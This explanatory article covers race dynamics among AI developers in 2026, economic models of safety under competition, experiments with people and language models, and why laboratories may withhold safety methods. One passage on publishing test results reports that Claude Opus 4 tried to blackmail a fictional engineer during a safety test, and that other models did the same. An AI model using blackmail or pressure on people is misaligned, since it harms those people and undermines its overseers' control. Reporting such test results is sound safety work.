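# Race dynamics among AI developers, and why an alignment method that is safe to release may not lower total risk

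## What must happen before a safety method lowers total risk?

Race dynamics among AI developers are the pressures that arise when several companies or countries build similar AI systems at the same time and each stands to lose by coming second. They matter to AI safety, the field that tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm, because one laboratory's discovery protects the world only to the extent that other laboratories act on it. Researchers can publish a way to make AI systems behave better and still face as much danger a few years later as they did before.

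A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of AI risk, divides this work into stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it refines the model, often by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It then adds other parts, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, and deploys the system.

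The first users of a new model are often the developer's own staff. Outsiders know little about this internal use, which may matter a good deal because a company can use its newest model to help build the next one. According to a Macedonian news report, Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that internal models were roughly doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, though with many uncertainties.

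A developer can release a model with closed or open weights. It keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") of a closed-weight model private, and customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model once the developer publishes its parameters. Either way, the line between development and release can be blurry. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 Astra in the last three to four days before releasing it in November 2026. An OpenAI employee thought some early reviewers had missed those changes, which would mean they had judged a somewhat different model from the one customers received.

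### Safety methods and total risk

A safety method is any technique or practice meant to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Some safety methods guard against misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

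An alignment method is a safety method that makes a model pursue what its developers intend. It addresses misalignment, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes as a system pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions even though nobody involved meant any harm. One widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer.

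An alignment method is safe to release if publishing it does not itself raise AI capabilities or help anyone misuse AI. This definition covers only the method's publication, not the models that developers later train with it. The method may work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, or competitors may ignore it. Some well-known alignment methods might not meet even this narrow standard. The *International AI Safety Report* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the techniques for improving a model's performance, so publishing this method plausibly helped developers build more useful systems as well as better-behaved ones. Such a gain in capability from safety research is called a capability spillover. Other methods are more puzzling because they have no spillover, help no attacker, and still leave the world as dangerous as it was.

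Total risk, or aggregate risk, is the chance that any developer's system causes a catastrophe. The threshold for "catastrophe" is partly conventional. Grey and Segerie set it at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

Total risk is the combined risk from all developers, so it can never be lower than the risk from the most dangerous one. When a company tests a model before release, it learns at best something about that model with those safeguards, in the situations the testers thought of. The company's own risk is larger, because it also runs other models, including some it never sells. Even if it made all its systems perfectly safe, a careless competitor could still put everybody at risk. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes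 it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, includes a "hazard externality" among the components it measures.

### The chain from discovery to effect

If a developer discovers an alignment method that works and is safe to release, five things must still happen before the whole field benefits.

1. The developer publishes the method. It may instead keep the method to itself for commercial advantage.
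2. Rivals adopt it. They may refuse because of the safety tax, which is whatever a developer gives up in performance, money or time by using a safety method.
3. Rivals implement it properly. They may install a cheap or careless version that has the name of the method and little of its effect.
4. Adopters do not use the gain to take more risk. They may treat a safer model as room to build a more powerful one sooner, a response known as risk compensation.
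5. The developers that do not adopt it do not undo the benefit. They may reach the same capabilities without the method, or take the lead while the adopters spend time on safety.

Bad implementation is probably the least obvious of these failures, because the firm has adopted a safety method on paper. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives a hypothetical example. A company wants to put semi-autonomous software on drones. The software has a failure rate that satisfies the regulator and a popular "interpretability" feature, which explains to users why the system acted as it did. The company knows that the explanations are misleading and serve mainly to reassure users, but it is in a hurry and ships the product anyway. The regulators lack the expertise to notice the problem, and other companies do the same until there is a catastrophic incident.

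Outsiders would struggle to tell this case from real adoption. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of their advanced models, and even less about the models they keep internal. A developer's announcement that it uses a method is therefore weak evidence that the method is working.

Risk compensation can occur even when everyone adopts the method and implements it well. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, describes a safety breakthrough that every company and government knows about but that leaves deployed systems as risky as before.

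The five conditions come in sequence, so their chances multiply. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figures. The arithmetic suggests why a method that looks likely to succeed at every step can still be more likely than not to fall short overall.

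A safety method may still reduce risk if only some developers use it. For example, a developer that keeps its method secret may reduce its own contribution to the danger. If three of five companies adopt a method, the benefit could be large or very small, depending on which three adopt it, what the other two are building, and how close together the five are in the race.

### The developers in late 2026

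The leading closed-weight developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta somewhat behind them in most accounts. They release models in quick succession. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. An Indian news report, Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counts 12 models launched by these three companies and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, bringing their total for the year to 44.

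The lead changes within this group. In November, Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). The ranking still depended on the task. In Anthropic's own results, which TecAdmin reproduces, Carbon led on the AutomationBench test by 53.9 per cent to 51.4.

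Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the field. American companies also publish weights, including Amazon, with its Ergo model, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Giving a model away can make business sense. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days, and Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, points out that publishing the weights would let the model spread on other organisations' machines. Those organisations could also modify the model, and a modified copy may not keep the original's safety training.

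A company can also change its mind about openness. In August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which it had not done before for its top line of models. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model, according to the Korean OhmyNews report *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ by source. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. By this measure, the lag on 3 December 2026 was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and almost twice as long, 177 days, for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. It also finds that Chinese models, whether open-weight or not, have trailed American ones by an average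 of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. It suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and because American developers have become better at preventing distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its scoring method in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' results.

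All of these measures compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' true lead could be larger. Still, the published figures agree on the lead's order of magnitude. If the leading American companies all adopted an alignment method and nobody else did, models without it would probably match those companies' current public models within a year, and quite possibly within a few months.

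### Three meanings of "race"

People use the word "race" for several kinds of competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the risk as "AI developers or state-like actors" competing for "strategic or economic advantage". That definition is reasonable for a single survey item, but it covers competitors who want different things, so a safety method will work better with some than with others.

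In ordinary commercial rivalry, companies compete for customers, revenue and investment, with no fixed end point. OpenAI's 2019 paper describes the danger as a collective action problem in which each firm would prefer to release safe systems but fears that a competitor will get to market first. Competition sometimes encourages safety too, since customers want products that work. The same paper notes that nobody would pay much for a car without brakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. An alignment method that makes a product more dependable might therefore spread through the market without outside pressure.

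In a race to transformative AI, the competitors believe there is a finish line. Transformative AI means systems whose effects would compare with those of the Industrial Revolution. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent humans. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum strictly define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about AI development are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. They add that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race. They also argue that losing would be much less frightening if AGI did not bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that the winner could dominate everyone else. A developer that expects such an advantage has a strong reason to resent any delay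 and little reason to care whether a safety method pleases customers.

States compete over AI for power and security, and the main competitors are the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace how the idea of a race took hold in Washington, where a commission that advises on relations with China recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. Even if they are right, the belief in a race has consequences. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the language of an arms race to resist regulation, on the grounds that a country should win first and fix problems later.

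Rivalry between countries also limits what companies think they can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for pacing, which means holding AI development to the speed at which safety advances, instead of racing, which means developing at full speed. He accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be to allow pacing, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the worry is more psychological than technical, since talk of China catching up has continued while Chinese models have consistently trailed on the benchmarks.

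## Why does competition lead developers to cut safety?

A developer with no rivals can bear the safety tax, but one with a rival close behind may skimp on precautions it believes in because it expects the rival to skimp too. Economists and political scientists have modeled this risk mathematically, which makes it easier to see what the risk depends on.

Several of these models extend or respond to the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Disaster can be the probable outcome even though every team could make its AI perfectly safe.

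### A race that any team could run safely

The rules are short:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which it cannot change.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). If the team wins, *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI can do any harm.
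- A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. Then only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage in capability and *s* be the leader's safety level.

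If the runner-up accepts defeat, it receives 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To win, it has to make up for the leader's advantage by taking fewer precautions, lowering its safety level to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with roughly that probability, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − Δ.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It reaches that limit when the runner-up is indifferent between losing and winning:

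*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, and therefore *s* = Δ/*e*

At that point, the runner-up's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose total safety.

If the leader has a capability of 0.7, the runner-up has 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety level is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The runner-up sets its safety at 0.05. Each team's score, its capability minus its safety level, is 0.45, and under the model's rules the more capable team wins a tie.

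The leader cannot do better by raising its safety level above 0.25. If it chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.1 from losing, so it would overtake. The leader also has no reason to go below 0.25, since it already wins at that level.

Both teams could choose total safety at any time, but the leader would do so only if its lead were 0.8, four times its current lead. Publishing an alignment method that only explained how to build a safe AI would change nothing, because both teams already know how. The method would have to reduce how much safety slows them down, and even then they might use the gain to go faster.

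### More teams, more enmity and more information

To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability.

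The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse for them. When teams have full information, adding more teams also raises the risk because it narrows the gap between the top two. With μ = 2, the top team's average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

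More surprisingly, teams can take greater risks when they know more about their position in the race. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the spread of true information causes harm. A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to gamble than one that knows a rival is close behind. They thought AI research at the time was close to total ignorance, since teams knew their own resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. That doesn't describe today's companies well, because they compare their models on public tests every few weeks.

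Two of these patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information. For two teams with μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if both teams know each other's capability and 78 per cent if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five.

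### What happens when luck matters

If information always made races more dangerous, it would be an argument against asking developers to reveal what their systems can do. A later model suggests that the effect usually runs the other way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs for a race between two countries but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. A country with score *k*₁ beats a country with score *k*₂ with probability

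exp(*m k*₁) / [exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A country whose score is 0.1 higher than the other's wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* = 1, 62 per cent if *m* = 5 and 99 per cent if *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the role of luck shrinks to nothing and the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, including the runner-up's lower level of safety.

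Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. In their main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information becomes the safer of the two at about *m* = 6.

Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. If the countries find that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from recklessness and the stronger one has less need to cut safety. If they find that they are close, both cut safety. This second effect is severe when the highest score always wins, because a tiny cut in safety decides the race. If luck also affects the result, the same cut only slightly improves a country's chance of winning, so close rivals quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, there is a different danger, that weak countries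 will cut safety because they suspect they are behind. Luck does much less to reduce this risk-taking.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates this second danger. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how many missiles it had. Because they chose the example to illustrate their model, it does not test the model.

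It is unclear which result applies to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems to fit companies that train ever larger versions of similar models. But the lead has changed hands within weeks, and no one has gained anything permanent from holding it. A race to AGI with a real finish line might be far more decisive than the commercial rivalry before it. Nobody has measured *m* for either, so governments can't use these models to determine whether more disclosure would make developers safer.

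Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither country knows its capability, each country chooses only 55 per cent as much safety as before, unless it was at or near the maximum. Caution still slows a country down just as much, but it now removes only part of the danger. This version is closer to the situation of AI developers, since a company that comes second still has powerful systems.

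### Does it matter how many companies there are?

Economists have looked closely at how the number of competitors affects safety, because governments can influence that number, for example through merger policy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of reaching AGI first.

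They find that if a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a greater share of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival too, but it does not always make AGI more dangerous. In UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that firms with few competitors may use some of their extra resources for safety. She therefore favours limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain, which differs from simply restricting computing power.

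A year earlier, one of the three had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In the model in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a shared technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Going from one developer to two is dangerous, but each further developer makes the players less reckless.

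The incentive to loosen restrictions includes the factor (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. With more players, a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins, while the added danger to the player making it hardly changes. Under Polborn's formula, two rivals are the worst case as long as the players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe.

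Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whose AI can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a player that loses the competition can still destroy everyone, so adding competitors doesn't reduce the danger a player faces from its own carelessness.

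Polborn's assumption fits AI better in this respect, because a system from any developer could cause a catastrophe. But his players all share one threshold, so in his model ten equally careless developers are no more dangerous than one. If ten developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A large group of developers could therefore be more dangerous than a pair, even if each developer in the group were more careful.

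In Polborn's model, all players end up with the same level of restriction, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict it can be. A player who is more careful than the rest lowers its own chance of winning without making the world any safer, because the risk still depends on the player with the loosest restrictions. If winning depends strongly enough on small advantages, everyone chooses the loosest restrictions possible, even if they all care far more about surviving than winning.

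### Why a company might race and ask to be stopped

Heads of AI companies have warned that their technology could be catastrophic while spending billions of dollars to build it. Competition could explain this even if the warnings are sincere, which some people doubt. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

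An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a successful AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and 0 to its rival, a catastrophe is worth −1 to each, and any AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing one. Building it first is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to a firm, whereas both firms would get 0 if neither built it.

If the rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −0.6, since the catastrophe would hit it too. A firm that joins with an even chance of winning can expect −0.4, the average of −0.2 for winning and −0.6 for losing. Joining is still the better choice if the extra competition raises the chance of catastrophe to 70 per cent, which lowers its expected value to −0.55. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race, though both would be better off if neither did.

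A firm in this position has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita tells UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm can therefore race and still sincerely ask for regulation. But a particular company may not be sincere, since a leading company could also ask for rules that would mainly burden its smaller competitors. The details of a proposal are probably better evidence of sincerity than the speech announcing it, because a firm that wants to escape the race should be willing to accept limits that slow it down too.

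Other models have similar results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two firms may keep racing even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can be developed.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The firms in the models agree on the odds of disaster, or at least act on consistent estimates, but real developers disagree widely. If a company thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, that belief can explain why it races, without a "suicide region."

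### Races with people as players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as the models suggest in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, 2.4 units rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

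At the end of the race, a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

The next table gives the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, calculated from these rules.

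| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At the higher levels, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so their decision depends on what they expect the rival to do.

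Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. They were not. The researchers also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. Participants did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the statistics and the discussion agree on it.)

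The result in the title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the other player had just chosen it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It also depends on the player's last choice. The estimates are reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Even the response to the rival falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.057) in the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others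 from the start.

### Races with language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. They compared 60 player records from each of seven models with those of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

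People also varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play and found human examples of all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly Safe patterns. A model with the same average as people may still play quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost identical to the human one, but half of its records did not fit any of the 11 patterns.

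Some of the low-scoring models may not understand the game well enough to be called cautious. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 per cent. They did not report the same check for the seven models in the comparison with people, and larger models might do much better.

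The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe, and had more effect than the model's position in the race. In races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when leading and 33 per cent when trailing, which looks like fear of falling behind. When the instructions described the company's fictional executive as a keen risk-taker, both figures rose and the pattern reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when trailing.

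### What these games can show about companies

The human experiment makes it more plausible that people respond to recklessness with recklessness, which is one part of the theory. It cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival and there was no group working alone for comparison. The risk also fell only on the player, who could lose a few pounds, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to people outside the race.

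Companies have lawyers, safety staff, reputations and years to think, which might make them more careful than online participants. But they also have investors and much more to gain than £2, which might make them less careful. Experiments could narrow some of these gaps by adding a group without rivals, or a setback that takes money from bystanders. Until someone runs them, the games are better evidence that a mechanism exists than that it is strong. The results with language models are even weaker evidence about companies, because they change so much with the model and the instructions.

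### When competition makes AI safer

In all the race models above, precautions slow a developer down, but a lot of safety work makes the product better. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or invents figures in a financial report, the customer can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, fixing such faults adds to a team's score, so competition should encourage it.

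Competition can speed up or delay the release of a new system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may deploy too early when moving first brings a large advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also let a rival take the risk of going first, so that they can learn from its experience. Which happens depends on how much a firm loses by waiting.

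These arguments work best for ordinary failures, which happen often enough for people to notice, can be traced to a product, and mostly harm its users. They are much weaker for catastrophic tail risk, a small chance of enormous harm that falls largely on people who never bought the product.

One reason is that customers cannot observe a tail risk. If an AI agent ruins one task in 1,000, a company that gives it 10,000 tasks will see about ten failures and can compare it with a competitor's. But if one developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe each year and another had a one in a million chance, the more dangerous developer would still have a 99 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. Customers would have no way to tell the two apart, so they would have no reason to pay more for the safer one.

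Experts may not be able to supply the missing number either. Polborn writes that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would continue only if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real danger was that the physicists had the wrong theory. Bomb designers later underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test by a factor of 2.5 because they thought one ingredient was nearly inert.

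Another reason is that a company cannot pay for damage greater than its own value. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the company more than it could expect to lose without it. The threat of being sued afterwards does not fix this, and in the worst cases the courts might no longer be functioning.

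Letting a rival go first does not protect a firm from a global catastrophe either. A firm that waits can learn from a competitor's embarrassing product launch, but a catastrophe would harm it too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction, because lesser disasters and extinction would come from the same failure of alignment. If so, a company that fixes its AI to avoid paying for lesser disasters would also reduce the risk of extinction.

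Commercial pressure could well lead developers to fix some safety faults. A model that ignores its users' instructions in small matters might also ignore them in large ones, and customers would punish the small failures. But a model might behave well in ordinary office work and fail only when it has far more power than any customer has yet given it. Customers would reward its developer for the model's reliability, so the developer would have little commercial reason to look for the fault.

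## Should a developer publish a safety method or keep it?

A developer that discovers a useful safety method has to decide how much of it to share and with whom. It can publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the result, describe only the general idea, share the method privately with a few rivals, or use it without telling anyone. The developer's interests may differ from everyone else's when it makes this choice.

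### What the company gains and loses

Customers prefer a model they can trust, so a method that makes models more dependable is worth more to its owner if competitors lack it. Similarly, when Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed employees of self-driving car companies about why the companies rarely share crash data (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025), the employees tended to see safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than as public knowledge.

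Regulation can make a safety method more valuable as a secret. If a new law requires a level of safety that only one company knows how to reach, that company can keep selling while its rivals catch up. Publishing also carries legal risk, because a paper about a safety method usually has to describe the fault that the method corrects. A plaintiff's lawyer could use the paper to show that the company knew about the fault.

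Publishing the results of safety tests can also bring bad publicity. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. Much of the press coverage treated this as a defect in Claude, although models from other companies did the same in later tests. A company that saw this might conclude that it is safer not to publish such tests.

Many results probably stay unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Turning an internal experiment into a paper takes weeks that the researchers could spend on the next model. Some results are also too small or too specific to one company's systems to interest anyone else.

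Developers also have selfish reasons to publish. Researchers like to build a public record, so a company that lets them publish can recruit more easily. Outsiders may find flaws that the method's inventors missed, at no cost to the company. And a company can earn goodwill by giving a safety method away, as Volvo did after 1959 when it let other carmakers use its patented three-point seat belt.

A developer also benefits if its rivals are safe, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm it too, but it benefits much less than the world does. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could reduce the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by publishing a method. Publication would save the world $50 billion in expectation, but it would save the company at most $1 billion, because the company can't lose more than its $1 trillion value. If keeping the method secret would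 bring in an extra $5 billion, a company that considered only its own finances would keep it secret. The people who run the company might still publish it, since they would lose more in a catastrophe than their shares.

### How much do laboratories hold back?

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind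 now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind most of today's language models.

Six months is a short wait for an academic paper, but a rival could train and release a new model in that time. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed models.

Some of the reported restrictions bear directly on safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the researchers' claim that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Those results would have mattered to users of either company's products.

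DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. It did not deny the new rules in that response, and several insiders described them, so publication probably did become harder, as the report said. The report is much weaker evidence that DeepMind is withholding important alignment methods. The embargo covered commercially sensitive work, and in the same month DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to AGI safety.

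The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left the company in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that most of its safety work went unpublished and that it should release more. He also said the work focused on practical risks such as abuse, bias and self-harm. OpenAI researchers disagreed in public about his remarks. One said that OpenAI did publish most of its work on extreme risks, but that there was little of it. Another reported resistance to publishing such work on several projects.

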